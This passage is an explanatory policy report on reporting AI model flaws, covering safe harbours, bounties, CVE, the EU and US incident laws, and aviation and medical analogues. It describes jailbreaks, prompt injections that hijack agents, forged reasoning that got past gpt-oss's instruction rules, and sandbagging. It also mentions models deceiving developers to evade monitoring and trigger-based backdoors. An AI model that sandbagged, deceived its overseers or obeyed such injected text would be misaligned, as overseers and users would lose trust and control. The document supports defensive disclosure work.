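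Longpre and Kapoor's group also reported that these worries lead some testers to pick milder problems, such as harmful text instead of harmful images, or to share their findings only with close contacts. The evidence is informal, since it comes from conversations among the authors and their colleagues. All of them had done safety research, so the sample leaves out anyone who was too worried to start.

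### What changes when the weights are at home

Most of these risks come from using someone else's computer. A tester who has downloaded a model has no account that can be suspended, and the CFAA is hardly a concern on a machine they own. Longpre and colleagues cite freedom from suspension as a reason so much independent testing used Meta's Llama models. Section 1201 probably matters little either, because a trained refusal doesn't block access to a copyrighted work.

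Licence terms still apply to outside testers. The MIT licence on DeepSeek V4 permits almost anything, but Llama 2's licence ended a user's right to the model if they used its outputs in certain intellectual property lawsuits. An artist who found the model copying their work and went to court could therefore lose the right to keep testing it. Meta also reserved the right to decide alone whether a researcher was acting in good faith. It couldn't delete a downloaded copy of the model, but it could object to further use.

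Criminal law also applies wherever the model runs. In some countries it is a crime to knowingly generate certain material, particularly images and video, even for a test. A developer's promise not to sue doesn't protect testers from prosecution.

Some testers also worry about their careers, and having their own copy of the weights doesn't remove that worry. In a talk called *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre mentioned researchers who fear that upsetting an AI company will hurt their chances of getting a job there.

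A tester faces the other risks again if she wants to show that a flaw affects a real product. The moderator can safely try the spacing trick on her own copy of the guard model. But if she posts spaced-out insults on another network to see whether its filter catches them, she will probably break that network's rules and may upset the people she names.

### The 2024 safe harbour proposal

A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects good-faith testers from legal action or loss of their accounts. The 2024 proposal asked AI companies to make two voluntary promises, one about lawsuits and one about accounts.

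Under the legal part of the proposal, a company would promise not to sue anyone who tests in good faith and follows its disclosure policy. It would treat the testing as authorised under the CFAA, make no claim under the DMCA and waive any conflicting terms of service. If somebody else sued the tester, the company would make it known that the tester had acted in good faith.

Under the technical half, the company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise testers' accounts. It would offer a transparent appeal and reinstate anyone it had wrongly suspended. In return, testers would stay within the agreed scope, report flaws promptly, avoid harming users or taking their data, and keep vulnerability details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

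Under the proposal, people would be judged by what they did, so attackers could not gain protection just by calling themselves researchers. Someone who sold a jailbreak to fraudsters, for example, would have broken the rules and would not be protected. Longpre and colleagues insist that the company must not be the only judge of good faith, since it could decide that an embarrassing finding was malicious.

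Testers' accounts are harder to protect, because a company may have to block a suspicious user long before anyone can investigate. One solution is for universities or non-profits to vet testers beforehand and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan did something similar for researchers who wanted Meta's social media data. The other solution is an independent review after a suspension. Vetting would widen access only if companies accepted critical partners as well as friendly ones, and according to the proposal, they might not.

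For an open-weight model, technical protection is mostly unnecessary and legal protection is simple to provide. The guard model company could, at almost no cost, state that it won't enforce its licence against anyone testing the model in good faith.

### What companies and governments have done since

After reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research", although the limits of that phrase were unclear. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

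The bounty platform HackerOne (2026) then published a standard promise, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, for its customers to adopt. It covers attempts to bypass safeguards and tests for unintended outputs. Under HackerOne's guidelines, a company can't decide alone that a tester acted in bad faith or withdraw protection afterwards because of a disagreement. These terms address two of the main concerns behind the 2024 proposal.

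Companies must opt in to HackerOne's AI safe harbour, whereas its older safe harbour for ordinary security research is on by default for new programmes. Adopting the AI safe harbour also doesn't change which products are in scope, so a company could display the badge and still leave its chatbot out of the programme.

Governments have moved more slowly. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced it would not charge people under the CFAA for good-faith security research. Testing a chatbot for racial bias may not count as security research, so the policy may not protect it. Cohen (2025), HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, still asked the White House's science office to work with the Justice Department on clear protection for AI testing.

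Researchers also asked for an exemption from section 1201 to test generative AI for bias, sexual content and copyright infringement. The Librarian of Congress refused in October 2024, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. The Federal Register (2024) records that the Register considered only models offered as online services. She concluded that companies' control over their platforms caused the researchers' difficulties, so an exemption wouldn't help. NTIA, a US agency that advises on telecommunications, had supported an exemption, citing academics who described a "chilling effect" on their work.

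The Copyright Office's refusal still helped testers in part. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Office explained that three common techniques do not by themselves violate section 1201: using jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban, and bypassing limits on how fast someone can send requests. A company could still sue over them under another law or its terms of service. Breaking encryption to test for something other than security probably remains illegal.

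The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* gives supporters of new exemptions until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence. The office intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for medical device repair, so the exemption for security research should continue until 2030.

### What vendors agree to hear about

A tester also needs to know whether a company wants the report. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. They took the vendors from lists of AI products by Gartner, a market research firm, then searched the web, bounty platforms and the vendors' own websites.

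The researchers found no way to report a flaw at 96 of the companies (36%). Another 40% paid bounties, 16% had a disclosure policy without payment, and the remaining 21 companies gave little more than a contact address. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned flaws specific to AI. The researchers sorted the relevant passages from those 48 policies by topic, and two researchers who independently coded a sample of 100 passages agreed closely.

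The policies often accepted AI flaws that resembled ordinary security problems and excluded flaws in the content of a model's output. The table shows how many times policies put some of the main types in or out of scope.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data that should be off limits | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
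| Adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause a mistake) | 4 | 1 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented information) | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, so the pattern could change if a few companies changed their policies. But the reasons companies gave suggest it isn't accidental. Eight saw no demonstrated security impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five said the problem was hard to reproduce. Google pointed out that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely.

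Some of these reasons make sense for a security team, which can't do much with a complaint that a chatbot sometimes invents facts. But many companies offer no other place to send such complaints. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 publicly reported incidents involving companies in their sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of companies accepted reports about such problems. News coverage probably exaggerates the mismatch, because journalists are more likely to hear about an offensive chatbot than a quiet data leak.

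A company whose policy doesn't mention AI flaws may still fix them. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had a policy that didn't mention AI, but it fixed a flaw that let attackers run their own code through a prompt injection. The study also had no access to the rules of private programmes. It therefore measures what an outsider can find out before reporting a flaw, not how companies handle reports.

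The moderator could report the spacing trick to some of these companies, because it is a kind of adversarial example, and most policies that mention adversarial examples accept them. But a catch rate of 88% instead of 95% doesn't fit any of the types in the table.

### Bounties for model behaviour

Some companies now pay for reports about what their models do. OpenAI runs a public Safety Bug Bounty alongside its programme for ordinary security flaws. It covers, among other problems, text that hijacks an AI agent and makes it take harmful actions or reveal a user's private information. According to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward*, the attack must work at least half the time.

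That rule saves reviewers from investigating chance results, but it also excludes serious flaws. If an attacker plants the text on a web page that 10,000 agents visit, a hijack that works 10% of the time will still affect about 1,000 of them. A tester could measure that rate quite precisely with a few hundred runs.

OpenAI does not reward jailbreaks that merely produce rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine. It may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and specific steps would fix them. The second condition favours problems with a simple repair, so a bias that OpenAI could reduce only by retraining the model might not qualify even if it did more harm.

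For the most dangerous subjects, companies pay more and admit fewer people. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that made the model answer five biology questions without triggering moderation. OpenAI later turned this into a permanent private programme and doubled the reward. Anthropic has offered up to $35,000 for a similar jailbreak. According to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, both companies required testers to apply or be invited, and to sign a confidentiality agreement.

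Bounties for bias are rarer. Piao and colleagues found that the travel search company Skyscanner supplied an example query for people who wanted to test its AI for bias.

### The gpt-oss challenge

The largest recent contest for an open-weight model began on 5 August 2025, the day OpenAI released gpt-oss. OpenAI offered $500,000 for previously unreported flaws in gpt-oss-20b, the smaller version, which Infosecurity Magazine noted could run on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. Participants could test the model without OpenAI's permission or an OpenAI API account, but they had to enter the contest through Kaggle, a data science competition site.

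Each team could submit up to five separate issues. According to the event listing, TheJoAI's *Red‑Teaming Challenge*, teams had to provide a reproducible report on each issue, upload their findings as data files, and explain how they found the problems and what they learned. They could also include a program that repeated the test. These submissions are a much better record than most red teaming produces.

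OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge attracted more than 5,900 participants and over 600 entries, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025). Ten winners received $50,000 each. Three of the seven judges worked for OpenAI, and the others included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception.

The teams published varied findings. One top-20 team studied safeguards that depend on the model reasoning about a request before it answers. Another team, which Durner named as a favourite in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, used forged reasoning to get past the model's rules about whose instructions to follow. Durner received an honourable mention for work on sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability when it appears to recognise a test. Holistic AI, one of the ten winners,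 stressed the risks of systems built around the model. It sells software for managing such risks and promoted it in the press release announcing its prize.

OpenAI wanted new kinds of failure, so a team could win without showing that gpt-oss fell short of any claim in its model card. The results therefore give developers a useful list of weaknesses to test for and complement OpenAI's own worst-case study of gpt-oss, but they don't show how often ordinary users would encounter those weaknesses.

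### What payment buys

Testers look for what a bounty rewards. Weedon (2025) noted in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* that the gpt-oss contest rewarded "novel" vulnerabilities. A team that precisely measured a known flaw or checked someone else's finding had little chance of a prize. At DEF CON, a small bounty for single examples instead led testers to submit many variations on the same jailbreaks.

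The size and number of prizes matter too. The gpt-oss prize fund averaged roughly $800 per entry, but about 98% of entries won nothing. A contest like that suits people who can afford to work unpaid, such as students and companies that want publicity. It is a poor fit for the moderator, whose report took a lot of unpaid work, used no clever technique, and is valuable mainly because it provides a reliable number.

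Paying only the first person to succeed also gives testers a reason to keep promising ideas to themselves, and the second person to find the same jailbreak gets nothing for confirming it. An unclaimed prize is weak evidence of safety unless the developer reveals how many people tried and how hard. A developer that wants to know how reliably its model behaves as promised would do better to pay people by the hour to run a planned test, and reserve bounties for finding flaws it didn't anticipate.

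Payment also affects how far readers can trust the results. The AI Evaluator Forum wants the pay of evaluators inside AI companies not to depend on what they find, but a bounty is paid only for finding a flaw. An evaluator who hopes to be hired again may go easy on the developer, while a bounty hunter may exaggerate. Sharing the raw data and having someone else rerun the test are a good defence against exaggeration, and both are easy to arrange when the weights are public.

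The developer's control over the rules is harder to correct for. A tester in a private biology bounty can reach an honest conclusion, but the company chose the model, the questions and the testers, and a confidentiality agreement may keep the result secret. This makes the tester more like a contractor than an independent evaluator. Gray Swan's contest with the UK AI Security Institute shows one way to share control. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other labs helped pay for the prizes, while the institute reviewed all the appeals that needed a human decision.

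Authorised testers can stay independent if the authorisation protects anyone who follows published rules and leaves them free to publish. The moderator didn't need authorisation. If the guard model company now paid her $1,000 for the report, her 300 posts and their labels would stay the same, and other people could still check them. But if it paid her to keep the 88% catch rate secret, other networks would go on choosing the model because of a false claim.

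## How other fields handle reports of danger

The moderator found the spacing trick before any harasser used it. Most laws on reporting danger would not cover the discovery, because they apply only after someone has suffered harm or an attacker has struck. Software security, aviation and medicine also have ways to handle warnings that come before any harm, and some of these would suit open-weight models better than others.

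### Software: tell the vendor first

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the vendor first and the public later. The timetable is mostly a matter of custom. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for bugs in other companies' software, popularised a 90-day limit for vendors to fix a bug. If the vendor fixes the bug in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing technical details, so that users can install the fix. CERT/CC normally publishes after 45 days.

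Since July 2025, Project Zero has also announced each report within about a week of filing it. The announcement names the vendor, the product and the deadline but gives no details of the bug. This would work well for open-weight models. A network about to adopt version 1.2 of the guard model could see that a report was pending and wait, while harassers would learn almost nothing about the flaw.

People need a common name for a bug once it is public, and the CVE catalogue provides one. A CVE record has a number and identifies the affected product and the type of weakness. More than 530 organisations can issue the numbers, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026), and many are companies that number bugs in their own products.

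A company could use that power to deny that a bug exists, so the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) limit it. The company gets the first chance to issue a number. If the bug is already public and the company refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a root must decide whether the bug is a vulnerability. If it is, the root has another authority issue the number. If the bug is still secret and the company denies that it is a vulnerability, the finder has to open a dispute. MITRE can overrule a company that issues numbers only for bugs above its own risk threshold.

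Some disputes are never resolved, so the catalogue marks those records as "disputed" and explains why. According to the minutes of the CVE Board (2025), some participants wanted a group with several perspectives to make a final decision, while others preferred to show users both sides. Showing both sides would work fairly well for an open-weight model, because readers could rerun the test themselves.

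Two other rules suit open-weight models. The first is that authorities should number a vulnerability even if no fix exists or the product no longer gets fixes, so people can learn from the catalogue about flaws in old copies that nobody will repair. The second is that products with the same vulnerable code share one number. If this rule applied to models, one number could cover a flaw in the original guard model and in every renamed or compressed copy where somebody had checked that the flaw remained.

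### Severity scores

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a bug from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, which is still in wide use, the scorer rates the damage to confidentiality (*C*), integrity (*I*) and availability (*A*) as none (0), low (0.22) or high (0.56). If the damage stays within the vulnerable component,

*impact* = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)].

The scorer adds at most about 3.9 points for how easy the attack is, based on factors such as whether the attacker needs an account. The scorer then rounds the total up to one decimal place and caps it at 10. If the impact is zero, the whole score is zero.

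The spacing trick leaks no data, alters no files and stops nothing from running, so it would score 0. But a scorer who counted a missed insult as a small loss of integrity would get an impact of 6.42 × 0.22, or 1.41. The trick requires only an ordinary account, which adds 2.84 points and brings the score to 4.3 after rounding. The score would be the same whether the trick worked on 5% of insults or 95%.

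Scorers also disagree about ordinary software. *From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) describes manual scoring as slow and "often influenced by subjective interpretation". The researchers had several language models score more than 31,000 CVE entries. The models tended to make mistakes on the same entries, partly because the descriptions lacked important context, and combining the models' answers helped only slightly. A useful score for model flaws would need at least the failure rate, the number of people exposed and the harm from each failure, none of which is a direct input to CVSS 3.1.

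### Whether a model can have a CVE number

The CVE Program forbids its numbering authorities to accept or refuse a bug solely because it involves AI. But a vulnerability must have a security impact, and getting past "inherently imperfect detection" usually doesn't count. The exceptions are when the detection method is fundamentally ineffective or a particular implementation has its own bug. The rule doesn't mention guard models, but they are clearly imperfect detectors, so the spacing trick probably wouldn't get a CVE number.

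In an older case described by Cattell and colleagues, the security company Skylight Cyber found a weakness in Cylance's machine-learning malware detector. CERT published a notice about the weakness, but it never received a CVE number. A weakness in Proofpoint's email filter that helped attackers build a copy of the filter's model did receive one.

Applications built around models fit software vulnerability reporting more easily than the models themselves do. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists CVE-2024-3303, a prompt injection in the coding platform GitLab that let an attacker extract the contents of a private issue. This is a plain loss of confidentiality, and GitLab could fix it with a new version.

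Companies that issue CVE numbers make a similar distinction. OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses from its CVE policy and directs people to its safety channels. It generally assigns CVE numbers to vulnerabilities in software it distributes, but not to those on its own servers. OpenAI distributes the gpt-oss weights, but the policy would still exclude a gpt-oss jailbreak because jailbreaks concern the model's behaviour.

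NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues for this division. Malicious code hidden in a model file runs because of a weakness in the program that loads the file, so the CVE number belongs to that program. Jailbreaks and leaks of training data affect models in general, so a number for one model would give users little they could act on. NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for weights deliberately trained to misbehave when they encounter a hidden trigger. The CVE Board's AI working group gave the Board a similar view, that most problems arise in applications and not in models.

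NVIDIA's argument is convincing for attacks that work on almost any model, but weaker for a flaw in one open-weight release. The guard model is a fixed file with a version number, and if version 1.3 catches spaced-out insults, networks could use a public number for the flaw to identify exactly which file to replace. The bigger obstacle is that harassment isn't a breach of security. Widening the CVE definition to include it would give security teams thousands of entries they lack the expertise to judge. A separate catalogue, such as the Common Flaws and Exposures list that Cattell and colleagues propose, makes more sense.

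The CVE record for a flaw in an AI application may leave out important details. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) studied security notices on GitHub and found that the standard weakness categories describe the coding error but not whether an attack works through the model. Two notices could both list command injection, even though one attack requires access to the program and the other requires only a cleverly worded email that the model reads.

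### The flood of 2026

The CVE system is under severe strain. By 13 November, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 entries for 2026 (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of what the company is seeing to people searching for bugs with AI. No single AI company is responsible, and VulnCheck credits Anthropic's bug-finding programme with only 442 entries, about 0.5% of the total.

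More entries don't necessarily mean proportionally more danger. Cornelißen reports that, by VulnCheck's count, attackers still exploit about 1.4% of vulnerabilities. But if that share holds while the total doubles, defenders face twice as many exploited vulnerabilities. Google, which seems to count more narrowly, found 141 exploited vulnerabilities between January and August, already more than the 127 in all of 2025. Google's researchers also say hackers are getting better at using AI to study patches and attack systems that haven't installed them (Greig, 2026). Repairs to open-weight models can reveal flaws in the same way.

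The bottleneck is checking reports. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Madison Ficorilli of GitHub said at DEF CON that the first four months of the year were full of inaccurate AI-generated reports. Most are now valid, but the bad ones have become so convincing that it is sometimes quicker to fix the reported bug than to work out whether it exists. At a forum held by the CVE Program (2026), Chris Nims of the bank Capital One said that about 80% of the AI-generated fixes under discussion needed no changes, although people still review them. Developers of language models can't so easily fix a flaw before confirming it exists, because retraining a model costs money and could create a real flaw.

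Fixing ordinary software too quickly is also risky. Microsoft, Apple, the bank JPMorgan Chase and two US government agencies all had outages in one week in November, and *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) cites reporting that suggests hurried patches were to blame.

NIST used to routinely add severity scores and product details to CVE entries in its National Vulnerability Database. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026) reports that submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that NIST has responded by adding this information only for the riskiest vulnerabilities. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), these are the ones that attackers are known to exploit and those in critical software or software the federal government uses. NIST labels the rest "Not Scheduled". A catalogue of model flaws would probably need a similar rule from the start, perhaps giving priority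 to widely downloaded models and to flaws that people are already exploiting.

The CVE Program is also trying to make the companies behind the flood do more of the work. Its six-month *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* lets OpenAI and Anthropic assign CVE numbers to bugs that their models find in certain other software. A person must validate each finding, and the company must provide reproducible evidence, tell the supplier before publication and, where feasible, propose a fix. These conditions would be sensible for anyone who submits hundreds of model flaws at once, but they are too demanding for someone like the moderator.

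It is uncertain whether this will be enough. Lindsey Cerkovnik of CISA told the Black Hat security conference that the programme "will find a way to scale", Cybersecurity Dive reported. At DEF CON, Katie Noble, who works at Intel and sits on the programme's board, doubted that it could keep up.

OpenAI has proposed a process for bugs that affect many products at once, based on two months of work on flaws in the programming language PHP. Zorz (2026) explains in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* that software distributors, hosting providers and security firms would learn about a bug before the public. The software's maintainers would choose which of these organizations to include based on their role in protecting others, how long they need to prepare and whether they can handle sensitive information. An open-weight developer could give similar early warning to companies that host its model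 and to its largest known users.

### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents affecting a product's security. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission (quoted in Brombach, 2026, *CRA Reporting*).

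*How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, asks manufacturers for a warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the event and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure becomes available for a vulnerability, or a month after the 72-hour notice for an incident. Manufacturers file each notice once, through an online platform that sends it to ENISA and the national security teams concerned. The notices aren't public, but the Cyber Resilience Act separately requires manufacturers to inform affected users.

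A vulnerability that nobody has exploited doesn't trigger this duty, however dangerous it is, but anyone may report one voluntarily. The Act will also require manufacturers to have a coordinated disclosure policy, but most of its requirements don't apply until December 2027.

The Act is less strict for open-source projects. Volunteers who publish free software without making money from it generally have no duties. An open-source steward, such as a foundation that supports a project for commercial use, must report exploited vulnerabilities only to the extent that it is involved in development, and authorities can't fine it. A company that sells a product containing free software has the full duties of a manufacturer.

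It is unclear how this applies to open-weight models. The Act defines software as computer code, so a developer could argue that a file of weights isn't software. The argument is weaker if the release includes a program to run the weights, and it wouldn't help a company that sells a moderation tool containing the guard model.

Making the seller responsible suits open-weight models well, because the seller knows its customers and can update their product. The 24-hour limit suits the original developer much less, because it starts only when the developer becomes aware of an attack, which may never happen. The final deadline depends on when a fix is available, not on when people install it, so the guard model company could file its last report while most networks were still running version 1.2.

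### Aviation: confidential reports of mistakes

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 crashed into a mountain on its way to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance and descended too early. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake a few weeks before and survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the pilots at TWA.

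The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report unsafe situations to its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), whether or not anyone was hurt. NASA's analysts may call the reporter with questions. They then remove anything that identifies the person, add the report to a public database and alert the FAA or others if a hazard is urgent.

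Reporters also get limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it won't fine the person or suspend their licence, provided they reported it to NASA within ten days. The violation must have been unintentional and can't have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The person must have had no violation in the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation. Accidents go through a separate system, in which the aircraft's operator must notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately.

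AI flaw reports could go to an independent body that, like NASA, has no power to punish and no products to defend. An engineer could report that a developer had skipped a safety test, or a network's administrator could admit to having set a guard model's threshold wrongly for a month. Nobody would need to prove harm. The body could then warn other developers, whereas United's warning did not reach other airlines. Removing names also loses little when the weights are public, since anyone can check the prompt and the file hash without knowing who sent them.

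The immunity is harder to copy because it depends on the FAA, which controls pilots' licences and can promise not to suspend them. No agency licenses people who test language models. These testers mainly fear that companies might sue them or close their accounts, so a safe harbour has to come from those companies or from a new law. Aviation workers are also trained and know about ASRS, whereas someone who downloads a model may not know that its developer wants reports.

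### Medicine: dangerous malfunctions and missing reports

US rules on medical devices come closer to requiring reports of flaws that haven't harmed anyone. A manufacturer must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days if its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. The deadline is five working days if urgent action is needed to protect the public.

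Hospitals must report device-related deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within ten working days. Doctors and patients may report voluntarily. The FDA publishes most device reports in a database called MAUDE, and submitting a report isn't an admission that the device caused the harm. Cattell and colleagues note that the FDA also requires device companies to run disclosure programmes for security vulnerabilities, so a security researcher can warn a manufacturer before any patient is harmed.

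Many problems with medical devices and drugs are never reported. In 1986 the US General Accounting Office found that hospitals reported less than 1% of device problems to the FDA, and that the more serious problems were the least likely to be reported. Congress made reporting compulsory for hospitals in 1990. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that a median of 94% of drug side effects went unreported. Both figures are old, and the studies defined a missing report in different ways, but with under-reporting on that scale, a low number of reports is almost no evidence of safety.

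The malfunction rule would be worth copying. Under a similar rule, developers would have to report any reproducible failure that would probably cause serious injury in ordinary use, such as a medical chatbot recommending overdoses for toddlers. Most of the insults the guard model missed would fall below that threshold, but missed death threats might not.

The rest of the system depends on knowing who made a device and where it is. A manufacturer can recall a faulty pump by writing to every hospital that bought one. The developer of an open-weight model has no list of who holds copies, and the person who altered a copy may be an anonymous Hugging Face user. The duty would therefore work best for companies that sell or host a finished product, as with the Cyber Resilience Act.

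### AI laws: mostly after the harm

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report such incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them, but within 10 days if somebody died and 2 days if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, in most cases until December 2027.

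The provider is usually whoever puts the finished system on the market under its own name. If a company builds a hiring tool on Alibaba's Qwen and the tool rejects applicants because of their race, the company, not Alibaba, has to report it.

A separate duty covers the most powerful general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and its developer must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork, unless they pose systemic risk. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, is above the threshold because its training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations. Somebody who removes a model's refusals with little computing wouldn't take on the developer's duties, because under the Commission's 2025 guidelines that generally requires using at least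 a third of the original computing.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice interprets "without undue delay" as deadlines of 2 to 15 days. Developers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, though such theft matters little once a developer has published them. Under the code, developers should also look for incidents in news reports and research and make it easy for users and other companies to report them. This is especially useful for open-weight models, because their developers have few other ways to learn of incidents. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025.

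California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, so it wouldn't cover Llama 3.1 405B. Covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents the law defines involve actual harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

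That exception also makes reports more likely to come from closed models, because a developer can see such deception only in systems it runs itself. The law doesn't exempt open-weight developers, but it is unclear whether a copy that someone else has retrained still counts as the developer's model. Members of the public may also report critical incidents. The law protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but not outside testers. The office keeps individual reports confidential and will publish anonymised summaries from 2027.

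New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, also targets the largest developers. It requires them to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred.

None of these laws would require the guard model company to report the spacing trick, because the model is far too small for the rules on powerful models and nobody has suffered serious harm. Longpre and colleagues cite Article 73 as a reason to build common reporting systems such as FLARE-AI, but most reports to such a system would be voluntary. Regulators can learn from incident laws which dangers have already led to incidents. To learn about a flaw before it causes one, they need something closer to the FDA's malfunction rule or to ASRS.

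### The rules side by side

| | Software disclosure and CVE | Cyber Resilience Act | US aviation (ASRS) | US medical devices | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What is reportable?** | Security vulnerabilities | Exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents | Unsafe situations and mistakes | Deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions | Serious incidents | Critical safety incidents |
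| **Before any harm?** | Yes | Voluntary, unless attackers are using the vulnerability | Yes | Yes, if a repeat would probably cause serious harm | Generally no | Only for certain deception by a model |
| **Who reports?** | Anyone may | Manufacturers must, stewards in part; others may | Aviation workers may | Manufacturers and hospitals must; others may | Providers must | Developers must; the public may |
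| **To whom?** | The vendor, then a numbering authority | National security team and ENISA | NASA | FDA, manufacturer or both | National authority or AI Office | Office of Emergency Services |
| **How fast?** | No legal limit; publication often after 45 or 90 days | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report | 10 days to qualify for immunity | 30 days for manufacturers, or 5 working days if urgent | 2 to 15 days for high-risk systems | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
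| **What protection?** | Whatever the vendor promises | Confidential handling | Names removed; limited immunity | A report isn't an admission of fault | Confidential handling | Protection for some employees |
| **Who decides?** | The vendor first, then a root or dispute process | The manufacturer, under official supervision | NASA assesses hazards; the FAA judges violations | The manufacturer, under FDA supervision | The provider investigates; authorities can act | The developer, under state supervision |
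| **What is published?** | A CVE record | No individual notices; users get warnings | Reports without names | Most reports | No routine publication | Anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |
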